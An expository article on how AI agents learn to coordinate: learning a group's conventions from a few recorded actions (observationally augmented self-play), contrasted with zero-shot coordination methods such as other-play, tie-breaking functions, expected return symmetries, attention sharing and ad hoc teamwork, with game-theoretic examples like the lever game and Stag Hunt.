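# Learning to coordinate from recorded behaviour of other agents, compared with zero-shot coordination

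## Why agents trained apart fail to coordinate

Drivers keep left in England and right in France. Either rule works if everyone on the road follows it, but a driver who keeps right in England is likely to cause a collision. Software agents face the same problem whenever they join a group with settled habits, such as which side of the road to use or what a signal means.

Learning to coordinate from recorded behaviour is a branch of multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of how several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The designer of a new agent collects records of how a group of existing agents behaves and uses them to train the new agent before it meets the group. Researchers in a related field, zero-shot coordination, collect no such records and look for a training method that would let independently built agents coordinate the first time they meet.

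### Conventions and equilibria

Much of the modern discussion of conventions starts from the philosopher David Lewis, who argued in 1969 that a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Convention*, 2007). A convention sustains itself because nobody has a reason to depart from it while the others conform, and it is arbitrary because another regularity could have solved the same problem.

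Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, describe the idea in the notation of a Markov game. At each step, the world is in some state, and every player receives an observation of that state, often a partial one, and picks an action. The actions together determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy πᵢ gives player i an action for every observation, and π₋ᵢ denotes the policies of all the other players. Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) is player i's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, when it follows πᵢ and the others follow π₋ᵢ.

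A best response to the fixed policies π₋ᵢ, written BR(π₋ᵢ), is a policy that maximizes Vᵢ. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the rest. If everyone drives on the left, each driver does best by keeping left, so "all left" is an equilibrium. For the same reason, "all right" is also an equilibrium.

A convention is one of several equilibria that are incompatible with each other. Two equilibria π and π′ are incompatible if combining one player's policy from π with everyone else's from π′ gives a mixture (πᵢ, π′₋ᵢ) that is not an equilibrium. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are incompatible because a single left-hand driver among right-hand drivers would gain by changing sides.

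Conventions in this sense need not be equally good. In the Stag Hunt, a standard example in game theory, two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. Each gets 2 if both hunt stag, a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who hunts hare always gets 1. "Both stag" and "both hare" are equilibria, and they are incompatible because a stag hunter whose partner hunts hare would rather switch. Lewis's definition of a convention also requires that when nearly everyone conforms, everyone prefers the rest to conform too. A hare hunter has no such preference, because he gets 1 whatever the other hunter does. The philosopher Seumas Miller, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts that hare hunting is therefore not a convention. He argues that stag hunting could still be one, and that Lewis was wrong to require every convention to have a conventional alternative.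 Lerer and Peysakhovich do not impose Lewis's condition about preferences, and they count both equilibria as conventions.

The formal test shows whether an agent would gain by deviating, but not how much return agents lose when their conventions don't match. *ConventionPlay* (2026) therefore defines two policies as compatible if they earn a high return together. Under this definition, an adaptive policy can also belong to several conventions at once and follow whichever one suits its partner.

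### Self-play in zero-sum and cooperative games

Designers usually train agents for games by self-play, in which one learning process controls all the agents and improves each against the current versions of the others. If self-play converges, it reaches an equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, chance factors in training, such as the random starting point, can determine which one the agents reach.

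In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, these accidents do no harm. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called a game solvable if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that a player can switch to its strategy from any other equilibrium and the result is still an equilibrium. He observed that every two-player zero-sum game has this property. To see why, let V(x, y) be the amount Alice wins from Bob when she plays x and he plays y, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria.

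- Bob cannot reduce his loss by leaving y for y′ while Alice plays x, so V(x, y) ≤ V(x, y′).
- Alice cannot raise her winnings by leaving x′ for x while Bob plays y′, so V(x, y′) ≤ V(x′, y′).
- The same reasoning with the two equilibria exchanged gives V(x′, y′) ≤ V(x′, y) ≤ V(x, y).

The chain ends where it began, so all four values are equal. Alice's x secures her at least this amount against anything Bob does, and Bob's y′ holds her to at most this amount, so neither can gain by deviating from (x, y′). A Go program trained only against itself can therefore play a stranger safely, because no opponent can exploit a fully converged strategy. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein et al., 2021) limits the point to optimal opponents. Against a weak player, a program could still score higher by knowing that player's habits.

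The argument fails when the players share a reward, because Bob no longer wants to push V down and the first inequality doesn't hold. Nash's paper gives an example in which two players each choose between two options, and both receive 1 if they match and −10 if they do not. Matching on either option is an equilibrium, but if the players follow different equilibria, they each get −10, and Nash classed the game as unsolvable. In a third equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin, and the average payoff is −4.5. A player can guarantee that average by tossing the coin, even without knowing anything about the partner. If the player has learned which option the partner always takes, they can match it and earn 1, which is 5.5 points more.

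Researchers detect the problem with cross-play, which tests agents from separate training runs together. *ConventionPlay* arranges the results in a matrix whose entry Xᵢⱼ = J(πᵢ, πⱼ) is the return that policies i and j earn as a pair. High scores within runs and low scores across runs indicate incompatible conventions. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each training run converges at random on left or right, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

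Lerer and Peysakhovich demonstrated this failure in a simulated traffic game. Ten agents moved about a grid, and each could see nearby agents and the direction of its own goal. An agent gained 1 point for reaching a goal, lost 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. The rewards favoured neither side of the road. Over 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Agents did well with their training partners, but an agent did worse when it joined nine agents from a run with the opposite habit.

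Separately trained agents have a fair chance of agreeing by luck when there are only two conventions, but almost none when they must communicate. In another game from the same paper, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and must direct a listener to it with one of 20 symbols. Even if each landmark must have a different symbol, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible languages. If every run picked one of these at random, two runs would agree about once in 6,840 pairings, and separately trained pairs did communicate badly. Researchers are still working on this problem. For example, *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) starts from the same failure of self-play agents with new partners.

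Some local customs cause no such trouble because the environment specifies them. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) adapted a driving policy from Boston to Singapore, where traffic keeps to the other side, without recordings of Singapore drivers. They ran self-play in a simulator built from the Singapore map and penalised the policy for straying from a policy trained on Boston drivers. The share of trips that reached their goal rose from 42% to over 90%. The map specified the direction of traffic, so the policy did not have to arrive at one through self-play. The designer has to learn a convention from the group when no map or rule book records it.

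### What the designer has to work with

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's learning problem, a group already plays some equilibrium that the designer does not know. The designer can simulate the task as often as needed, with any policies for the players. The designer also has a small dataset D of states sampled from the group's play, each paired with the action a member took there. The designer must use the simulator and dataset to produce one policy πᵢ that is a best response to the group's π₋ᵢ. The test places this one agent in the group and measures its reward.

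Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, score the newcomer somewhat differently. They average the reward over teams of N that contain from one to N − 1 copies of the new agent, with copies of a fixed "base" agent in the remaining seats. In both versions, existing members do not adjust to the newcomer. The assumption that the group has reached an equilibrium is easier to defend for trained software than for people, who make mistakes and change their habits.

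Training the agent with the group is impractical because, as Tucker and colleagues point out, every member would have to take part in every training episode. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their traffic agents for 800,000 episodes, which is too many for a group of human drivers, and the agent would crash into them early in training.

Each record in D is paired data because it joins what a partner observed to what the partner then did. If a record holds the full state, the simulator can reconstruct the observation from it. Paired data can be hard to collect outside a simulation. Tucker and colleagues note that for an English driver, it would have to cover everything from the view in the rear-view mirror to the driver's mental workload. A roadside observer sees only the driver's actions, and records of actions alone are unpaired data.

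Treutlein and colleagues describe this kind of training as learning a compatible strategy "offline", meaning that the agent does not interact with its future partners during training. The word has a stricter meaning in offline reinforcement learning, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines as learning from a dataset collected once, with no contact with the environment until training is over. Each record in such a dataset typically contains a state, an action, the next state and the reward, a format that *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also uses.

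A learner without a simulator has to work out from its records how the world responds to actions and which outcomes are rewarded. A designer with a simulator can find out both by running it, and needs records of the other players' behaviour only to learn which convention the group follows. A handful of records may be enough for that.

### Why copying the group is not enough

The obvious way to use D is to imitate the behaviour recorded in it. Behavioural cloning does this by using supervised learning to train a policy that predicts the recorded action from the recorded observation. Imitation is a sound goal here because, in an equilibrium, each member's policy is a best response to the others, so a newcomer that perfectly copied the member it replaces would also play a best response. The difficulty is learning an accurate copy from little data.

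A cloned policy makes occasional errors, and its errors change what it sees next. A cloned driver who drifts slightly out of lane faces a view that no recorded driver faced. The data contain no example of how to recover, so a further error becomes more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a cloned policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, it can incur an extra penalty of up to T²ε over a task of T steps, where the penalty for each step lies between 0 and 1. With an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, T²ε is 100, the largest total penalty possible. If errors did not lead to further errors, the same policy would make one mistake on average.

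Later theory ties the lost reward to the amount of data. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a bound of |S|H²/N for cloning a deterministic expert, one that always acts the same way in the same state. Here |S| is the number of states, H the length of the task and N the size of the dataset. The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on the H² without further assumptions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) assumes that the learner uses one rule at every step, can represent the expert's policy exactly and trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the recorded action a low probability. With a deterministic expert, the lost reward then grows only in proportion to H, and does not grow with H at all if the total reward has a fixed ceiling.

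Compounding errors are therefore less inevitable than the older analysis suggested, but cloning can still fail when the dataset is tiny. The bound of Foster and colleagues shrinks only in proportion to the number of expert trajectories, which are complete records of the task from start to finish. In the traffic game, Lerer and Peysakhovich worked with as few as 20 isolated observations, two for each of the ten agents, and cloning alone did not produce a competent driver from these.

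Cloning worked for the speaker, which only needs a table mapping three landmarks to three symbols. It failed badly for the listener, which has to steer towards a landmark over many steps. With datasets of fewer than 1,024 examples, the listener's scores were too low to appear on the paper's chart.

In observationally augmented self-play, the method Lerer and Peysakhovich propose, an agent learns to drive in a simulator and uses observations of the group to choose which side of the road to drive on. Twenty observations are too few to teach an agent to drive, but seeing one car in its lane can be enough to show which side the group uses.

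## Best response to a known group, or a policy that strangers can agree on

An agent that sees one car in its lane can learn which side to drive on, because the other drivers have already settled on one. If the agents will all be strangers to each other, their designers have no settled group to observe and need another way to arrive at compatible policies. These are different mathematical problems, and a policy that solves one can fail completely in the other.

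### What each designer maximises

Take a game in which two players share a reward, and let J(π₁, π₂) be their expected return when one follows π₁ and the other follows π₂. A designer with records of an existing group seeks a best response to the partner's policy g, which is fixed but not fully known:

maximise J(π₁, g) over π₁.

In zero-shot coordination, there is no g to put into the formula. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine several designers who work independently on agents that will have to interact in situations nobody can list in advance, such as self-driving cars from different firms. The designers can't coordinate on the policies themselves, but they can agree on a learning rule σ, which takes any game D and returns a policy for every player in it. Each designer runs the rule, keeps one of the resulting agents and discards the others.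 The designers' problem is then to

maximise the average of J(π₁, π′₂) over σ,

where π and π′ come from separate runs of σ on D. The rule determines both players' policies, so the designers are choosing for everyone at once.

According to Treutlein and colleagues, methods that learn from other agents' behaviour seek a best response, while zero-shot coordination optimises all the agents to find a non-arbitrary equilibrium, which independent designers could all reach without agreeing beforehand on how to break ties. Hu and colleagues add that in zero-shot coordination, designers can count on the partner's designer having prepared for the same kind of meeting.

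The best-response aim suits an existing group because the group has already made its arbitrary choice and will not change it for one newcomer. This holds even when the group chose badly. In the Stag Hunt, both hunters would earn more by hunting stag together, but the best response to a partner who always hunts hare is to hunt hare. A newcomer that chooses stag because it is the better equilibrium will hunt alone and get nothing.

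Lerer and Peysakhovich state their goal as a best response, yet their method, observationally augmented self-play, trains a full set of policies towards an equilibrium. The equilibrium serves as an inference about the partners. A small dataset is consistent with many possible policies, and the best responses to these policies may differ. The assumption that the group plays some equilibrium leaves far fewer candidates. Ideally, the designer would search all the equilibria and pick the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability:

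maximise Σ log πᵢ(s, a) over the records, subject to πᵢ ∈ BR(π₋ᵢ) for every player i.

The newcomer then uses its own policy from that equilibrium. The designer discards the other policies, which are a reconstruction of how the group behaves. If the group is not playing an equilibrium, this reconstruction can be wrong even if it fits every record.

Hu and colleagues note that if designers could accurately predict what a person would do in any situation, zero-shot coordination with people would reduce to learning a best response to those predictions. Treutlein and colleagues also see coordination with people as one aim of zero-shot coordination, but they hope to achieve it by finding general principles behind how people solve coordination problems, without modelling human behaviour in each task.

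### The lever game and other-play

Hu and colleagues illustrate their approach with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without seeing the other's choice, and they score only if they pull the same one. If every lever pays 1 point, they can only guess, and their expected score is 0.1. In another version, nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9.

People often solve problems like this with clues from outside the game. When asked where to meet a friend they have lost in New York City, they choose a famous landmark. Hu and colleagues rule out such clues by assuming that the designers share no labels for actions, observations or states. Both designers can tell that one lever gives a reward of 0.9, but neither can refer to "lever 4" and expect the other to know which lever that is.

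Options that differ only in their labels are related by a symmetry. A symmetry φ renames the states, actions and observations of a game without changing how the game works:

- the probability of moving from φ(s) to φ(s′) after the action φ(a) equals the probability of moving from s to s′ after a;
- the reward is the same before and after renaming;
- the probability of observing φ(o) in φ(s) after φ(a) equals the probability of observing o in s after a.

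Suppose a robot has to reach a goal in the middle of a square room. Flipping the room left to right doesn't change the task if the actions "left" and "right" are also swapped. Applying a symmetry φ like this one to a policy π gives a new policy φ(π) that does in the renamed game what π does in the original. In the lever game, the symmetries are all the ways of reordering the nine levers that pay 1, while the 0.9 lever stays in place because it has no equivalent.

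Self-play looks for the π that maximises J(π₁, π₂). Hu and colleagues propose a different objective, which they call other-play:

maximise E_φ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over π.

Here E_φ is the average over a set Φ of equally likely symmetries. An agent therefore trains with a partner that follows the same policy but may have broken the game's symmetries in a different way. If π is "both pull lever 4", the renamed partner pulls lever 4 only one time in nine, so the policy scores 1/9. If π is "both pull the 0.9 lever", renaming changes nothing and the policy scores 0.9. Self-play never settles on the 0.9 lever, because a pair that trains together can score higher by agreeing on another lever.

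The argument that other-play is the best rule without shared labels has three steps.

- Renaming both players' policies in the same way leaves their return unchanged, so J(π₁, φ₂(π₂)) = J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁φ₂(π₂)) for any symmetry φ₁.
- If φ₂ is equally likely to be any symmetry, then so is the combination φ₁φ₂, whatever φ₁ happens to be. The other-play score of π is therefore the return that the players expect when each renames its own policy at random, independently of the other.
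- A learning rule without labels cannot tell π from φ(π), so it must be equally likely to return either. Every rule thus leads to some random mixture of this kind, and other-play selects the mixture with the highest return.

Hu and colleagues conclude that if one of two designers uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too. They call this a meta-equilibrium, an equilibrium between learning rules rather than policies, and argue that no other meta-equilibrium gives a higher expected return.

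A designer can add other-play to almost any self-play algorithm by giving each agent its own random renaming of the game in every training episode, but has to supply the game's symmetries. In the card game Hanabi, where the colours are interchangeable, other-play raised agents' scores both with separately trained partners and with human players.

The guarantee covers only partners who also use other-play. Suppose a group has settled on lever 4, which has a payoff of 1. A designer with a record of one member's pull can infer the convention, because that record has probability 1 under the equilibrium in which everyone always pulls lever 4. The expected returns, calculated from the lever game's payoffs, are as follows.

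| The newcomer pulls | Partner trained by other-play | Partner trained by self-play, lever unknown | Member of the lever-4 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| One of the nine at random | 0 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Lever 4 | 0 | 1/9 | 1 |

The agent with data earns a full point in the group, where an other-play agent earns nothing. Suppose that a share q of the partners are other-play agents, the rest belong to the group, and the newcomer cannot tell the two kinds apart before it pulls a lever. The 0.9 lever earns 0.9q on average and lever 4 earns 1 − q, so the 0.9 lever is better only if q exceeds 1/1.9, or about 53%. This threshold is calculated from the payoffs and does not come from Hu and colleagues. Because of it, a designer has to know roughly who the partners will be before choosing between the two aims.

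### Ties that other-play leaves open

The proof by Hu and colleagues assumes that other-play has a single best solution. Treutlein and colleagues found games in which it has several that are incompatible with each other.

Their simplest example has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players get 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. Neither lever stands out, so both players choose at random at first. If they happen to match, they can use that to coordinate in the second round, either by both repeating their first choice or by both switching to the other lever. If they don't match, they choose at random again, since nothing determines which player should switch.

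Repeating and switching are equally good under the other-play objective. Two agents that both repeat score half a point on average over the two rounds, as do two that both switch. An agent that repeats and one that switches lose half a point on average, because whenever they match in the first round they are certain to miss in the second. If training is equally likely to produce either policy, random pairings average zero, no better than pulling levers at random in both rounds. When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents on this game with other-play, the agents learned each policy about equally often.

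The label-free coordination problem makes the informal "no labels" assumption precise, to show exactly what had gone wrong. Each designer receives the same game with its labels shuffled at random and uses a learning rule to train policies for all the players. One agent from each designer then plays in the original game, with its actions and observations translated back. The best rule has the highest average return when every designer uses it. A rule that produces both repeaters and switchers is not the best, even though both policies maximise the other-play objective.

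Treutlein and colleagues fix this by adding a tie-breaking function, which ranks the best other-play policies independently of labels. Every designer trains several policies and keeps the one with the highest rank. In the experiments, a neural network with random weights produced the ranking by turning each record of play into a number. The program first renumbered the levers in each record in order of first appearance, so that pulling lever 1 twice looked the same as pulling lever 2 twice. With up to 32 policies to choose from, separately trained agents came close to the best possible score. They also proved that other-play with tie-breaking is an optimal rule for label-free coordination.

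They nevertheless see this optimal rule as a reason to abandon the formal problem. All the designers must use the same random network, which requires the kind of arbitrary prior agreement that zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. Some tie-breaks are easier to defend. For example, a general preference for simple behaviour would favour repeating over switching, and designers might well share that preference without discussing it.

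In other games, no sensible tie-break exists. Treutlein and colleagues describe a three-round version in which the players try to choose the same one of two levers in the first two rounds, and only the first player has an extra task in the third. The extra task is unrelated to matching, but it makes the players distinguishable. Other-play uses this difference to have one particular player switch levers, and the other stay put, if they fail to match in the first round. The choice of who switches is arbitrary, like the choice of which side of the road to drive on. It would be more sensible for both players to choose at random again, but that policy scores lower in label-free coordination, so no optimal rule for that problem would learn it.

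Treutlein and colleagues therefore suggest a different setting, in which designers may share high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not random seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they give no formal definition.

Experiments can test one part of this proposal, that other-play still works when designers write their programs differently. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) produced 22 implementations of other-play by varying details such as the network architecture, the learning-rate schedule and the starting weights, and trained each with eight random seeds. They discarded 11 implementations whose agents played badly even with their own training partners. Agents from the remaining 11 scored 4.89 on average with agents from the same implementation and 4.85 with agents from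 a different one, a difference well within the margin of error. This suggests that accidental differences in code do little harm. But a single team made all the variants from one base algorithm and tested them in one game, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when separate teams interpret the same high-level idea differently.

### Treating more policies as interchangeable

Other-play trains an agent to coordinate with partners that differ from it by a symmetry in the set Φ, so a larger Φ gives the agent more partners to accommodate. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel et al., 2025) examines how to choose Φ and describes two extremes. If Φ contains only the renaming that changes nothing, other-play is ordinary self-play. If Φ contains every possible rearrangement of policies, the agent learns a best response to a partner that acts at random. A useful Φ lies between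 these extremes and should connect policies that differ in ways real partners' policies might, without connecting good policies to bad ones that no sensible partner would use.

These two criteria do not rule out an arbitrary choice. A designer could pick a favourite policy and let Φ be all the rearrangements that leave it unchanged. Training would then produce that policy, and everyone who used the same Φ would coordinate perfectly. But the designers would in effect have agreed on a policy in advance, much as they do when they share an arbitrary tie-breaking function. Muglich and colleagues therefore require that the method for choosing Φ work across games and not be tailored to any one of them.

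They propose expected return symmetries, which turn the best self-play policies into other best self-play policies. A renaming can qualify even if it changes how the game unfolds, as long as the total return stays the same. In one example, two players receive a point immediately if they both choose action 0, or a step later if they both choose action 1. Swapping the actions changes the timing of the reward, so it is not a symmetry in the original sense, but it is an expected return symmetry because both plans are worth one point.

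The formal definition applies to policies that give every action some probability and better actions a higher probability. Without this condition, a transformation could preserve the return and still do anything in situations that the policies never reach.

An agent can learn these symmetries instead of receiving them from its designer. It first trains several policies by self-play and freezes them. It then learns transformations of their observations and actions that keep the policies' scores high. The transformations that best preserve the return form the set Φ, which the agent uses to train a new policy with the other-play objective. Each designer can do this separately, without knowing the rules of the game in advance.

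Muglich and colleagues compared populations of five agents in Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25. When separately trained agents played together, their median score was 0.12 for self-play training, 8.14 for other-play over the colour symmetries and 22.03 for other-play over learned expected return symmetries. Agents trained with the last method scored close to that with their own training partners, at 23.74.

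The results are much weaker in Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen in which two agents cook together. Expected return symmetries raised the average score between separately trained agents from 6.74 to 15.8, but the score with training partners fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between the two scores narrowed mainly because the agents became worse at working with their training partners.

The two-lever problem also remains. Renaming the levers cannot turn "repeat" into "switch", so the method treats them as unrelated policies and does nothing to make them compatible. Adding a third lever solves this. After a match, repeating is the only choice that needs no further agreement, because players who switch must agree on which of the other two levers to pull. After a miss, the one lever that neither player pulled stands out.

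The example above of a point now or a point later shows a drawback of the wider definition. If two designers both preferred the earlier reward, they would coordinate every time. Under expected return symmetries, the two plans are interchangeable, so a designer has no reason to use the difference in timing.

### Reaching agreement during the game

Removing arbitrary conventions leaves agents with nothing to coordinate on if every remaining option is equivalent. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (October 2026) isolates this problem in a game with five cards. Two players can point to cards for seven steps, then each privately chooses one. They score 1 if they choose the same card and 0 otherwise. Agents trained with ordinary self-play learn a private rule such as "always pick green". Other-play prevents rules based on colour or position but does not replace them,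 and its agents match only at the rate expected by chance, even with the partners they trained with.

The paper's method, MATE, gives agents a signal comparable to the one people in this situation might get from watching where the other person is looking. At each step, an agent receives a map of the parts of the scene that its partner's neural network weighted most heavily at the previous step. Because other-play shows the two agents differently arranged versions of the scene, the program first translates the map into the receiving agent's arrangement. An additional training objective rewards the agent for attending to objects that its partner will attend to next.

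Over the course of a game, the two agents' attention converges on one card, and they choose it. Agents trained this way matched in 87% of games with their training partners and 82% with agents from other runs. The experimenters then removed parts of the method one at a time. Without other-play, the agents went back to private conventions that worked perfectly with their training partners but failed with agents from other runs. Without the partner's map, they did no better than agents trained with other-play alone. The objective that ties attention to objects lets strangers interpret the shared signal, and without it the agents also fell to chance.

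MATE also did best with unfamiliar partners in two more complicated tasks. In a foraging game where two agents had to collect each apple together, it scored 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.229 for ordinary self-play. In an Overcooked V2 kitchen, it scored 132, compared with 117 for other-play, although the uncertainty around other-play's score was large.

This approach changes what makes an equilibrium non-arbitrary. The designers share a procedure that agents use to settle on a card during play, but the card itself can be arbitrary and may differ between pairs. The procedure needs more from designers than other-play does. Every agent must give its partner its attention map in a usable form, and training requires a detector that identifies the relevant objects. The experiments paired agents that differed only in their random seeds, so they do not show whether networks with different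 architectures would produce maps that are equally easy to follow.

Agents based on large language models read a description of the game in words, so they have access to the labels that Hu and colleagues excluded. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether such agents use the words well. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess scores 10 points and a wrong one scores −10. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. "Light on" could mean either animal, so without a prior agreement it is sensible for Alice to remove the wall, which guarantees a net score of 5 points.

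Many of the models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, thought the light naturally meant "dog". Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy did not produce a consistent convention. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases without this instruction and about 5% with it. Newer models were not reliably better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

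Hayler and colleagues propose giving all the agents the same written principles of coordination, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Agents given such a definition consistently removed the wall. The proposal is close to what Treutlein and colleagues meant by sharing high-level ideas but no code.

The same principles can stop agents from acting when there is no safe option. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that agents with a coordination-friendly definition never committed to an action in its tests, because they rejected every choice that depended on an arbitrary convention. The task required such a choice, as the card game did.

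### Ad hoc teamwork

A newcomer may also have to work with agents that follow a convention it has never observed and have not been prepared to work with strangers. Ad hoc teamwork is the study of how an agent can join unfamiliar teammates, who may have been trained by a different method or for a different purpose. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Bowling and McCracken introduced the problem in 2005, and Stone and colleagues defined it formally in 2010. Hu and colleagues give a robot joining an existing team to play soccer as an example of a typical task.

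Treutlein and colleagues describe ad hoc teamwork as learning a best response to a range of possible teammates. If P gives the probability of meeting each partner policy g, the agent should

maximise the average of J(π₁, g) over π₁, with g drawn from P.

This formula does not require the teammates to coordinate well with strangers. In the lever game, self-play agents might use any of the nine levers that pay 1, and an agent trained for that population would choose among the nine at random. It would average 1/9 of a point with a self-play agent and nothing with an other-play agent, which pulls the lever that pays 0.9.

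Researchers in this field usually let the agent learn about its teammates as they work together. It may start with a list of likely types of teammate and revise the probability of each type after every action it sees. Hu and colleagues contrast this with zero-shot coordination, in which the policy is fixed before the agents meet. A fixed policy can still respond to what the partner does. The agents that choose a successful lever again, or follow a partner's attention to a card, are carrying out a plan they learned in training.

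Papers use these terms differently. *CooT* (2025) uses "ad hoc teamwork" for any task with unseen partners, and treats zero-shot coordination as the branch in which agents do not adapt during the interaction. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) also describes tests with partners from a different learning algorithm as a measure of zero-shot coordination. Such tests drop the assumption that the designers agreed on a rule, and the argument that other-play is optimal depends on that assumption.

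Learning from recorded behaviour fits the same formula as ad hoc teamwork, with the probabilities in P concentrated on one group. If two players pull levers repeatedly and the partner always pulls the same one, an ad hoc agent can watch the first pull and match it from the second round onwards. If the designer has a record of an earlier pull, the agent can match it from the first round.

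## Guiding self-play with a few observed actions

Observationally augmented self-play (OSP) trains a newcomer in a simulator alongside stand-ins for its future partners. All the simulated agents learn from the game's rewards, as in ordinary self-play, and each also learns to reproduce any recorded actions of its real counterpart. *Learning Social Conventions in Markov Games* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) introduced the method, and its 2019 version added a theorem about when the records help.

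### Why the designer cannot search every equilibrium

A designer who only has to choose between left and right can write down both equilibria and keep the one that gives the records in D the higher probability. Larger games have too many possibilities to list. An agent in the traffic game can move in four directions or stand still, so if it could see only 100 different views, it would have 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. The designer would have to combine these with the policies of nine other agents and check whether every policy in each combination is a best response to the rest.

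No fast general method is known for this kind of search. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) proved in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with certain natural properties is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm stays fast on every game as the games get larger. For Markov games, deciding whether there is any equilibrium in which players don't randomise is PSPACE-hard, and computer scientists believe that such problems are harder still. Both results hold even for symmetric two-player games. They describe the worst case, so particular games can be much easier.

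Self-play can find an equilibrium without listing the others, and OSP uses D to make the group's own equilibrium a more likely result.

### Starting self-play from the data

Lerer and Peysakhovich first study best-response dynamics, a simpler learning process that they can analyse exactly. One of two players starts with some policy, and the other adopts a best response to it. The first player then adopts a best response to that, and they continue to take turns. If a player has several best responses, a fixed rule picks one. When neither player has a reason to change, the two policies form an equilibrium.

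This process always stops in some kinds of game. If the players share a reward, for example, a player only switches to a policy that raises the reward for both, and the reward cannot rise forever when there are finitely many policies. Shared-reward games are a kind of ordinal potential game, in which a single score rises whenever a player improves its own payoff. Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues (2024) explain in *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* that best-response dynamics in two-player games of this kind always reach an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and that the starting point determines which one. In other games, the process may never stop. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) found in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* that it converges in only a vanishingly small share of large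 games when players move in a fixed order.

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium A, written Πᴬ, is the set of starting policies from which the process ends at A. A designer who wants the simulated agents to reach A can therefore try to start them inside its basin. The procedure has three steps:

- choose a starting policy at random;
- in each state that appears in D, replace the policy's action with the recorded one;
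- run best-response dynamics from there, leaving the players free to change any action, including the recorded ones.

Lerer and Peysakhovich use a small example to show why making the simulated agents match the data throughout training can go wrong. Five agents each choose A or B, and each earns a reward equal to the number of other agents that made the same choice. The game has two equilibria, "all A" and "all B".

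Suppose the real group plays A, and the designer has a record of one agent doing so. If the training program forces that agent to play A, the other four can still settle on B. Each of them matches three others and earns 3, and would match only one by switching to A. The agent stuck on A earns 0, and the program prevents it from switching to B, which would earn it 4. The constraint has created an equilibrium that does not exist in the real game. A newcomer that learned to play B in this simulation would earn nothing when it joined four real agents playing A, although it could have earned 4 by playing A.

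If the agent starts at A but is free to move, it will switch to B when it finds the other four there. The simulation then ends at "all B", which is still the wrong convention for this group. But the simulation can now end only at equilibria of the real game, and the designer can look for conditions under which the data make the right one more likely.

The same concern arises in reward shaping, where a designer adds extra rewards to help an agent learn, because badly chosen rewards can change which behaviour is optimal. Potential-based shaping avoids this by giving every state a number, called its potential, and basing the extra reward on the change in potential as the agent moves between states. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates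 of the value of each action already include the potentials. Lerer and Peysakhovich follow this principle when they use the observations only to set the starting point.

### When a better starting point is guaranteed to help

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that starting from the data helps in games with a property they call Markov strategic complements. The name comes from economics, where two firms' decisions are strategic complements if more activity by one makes more activity worthwhile for the other. If one firm produces more cars, a maker of car-washing products has a reason to produce more as well. Similarly, in these games, the more consistently a partner follows a convention, the more an agent gains by following it too.

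To make this precise, they need a way to compare how close two policies are to an equilibrium A:

- A policy π is weakly closer to A than π′ if, in every state, π either takes the same action as π′ or takes the action that A prescribes.
- A game has Markov strategic complements if the following holds for every equilibrium A = (A₁, A₂). Whenever πᵢ is closer to Aᵢ than π′ᵢ, the other player's best response to πᵢ is closer to A₋ᵢ than its best response to π′ᵢ.

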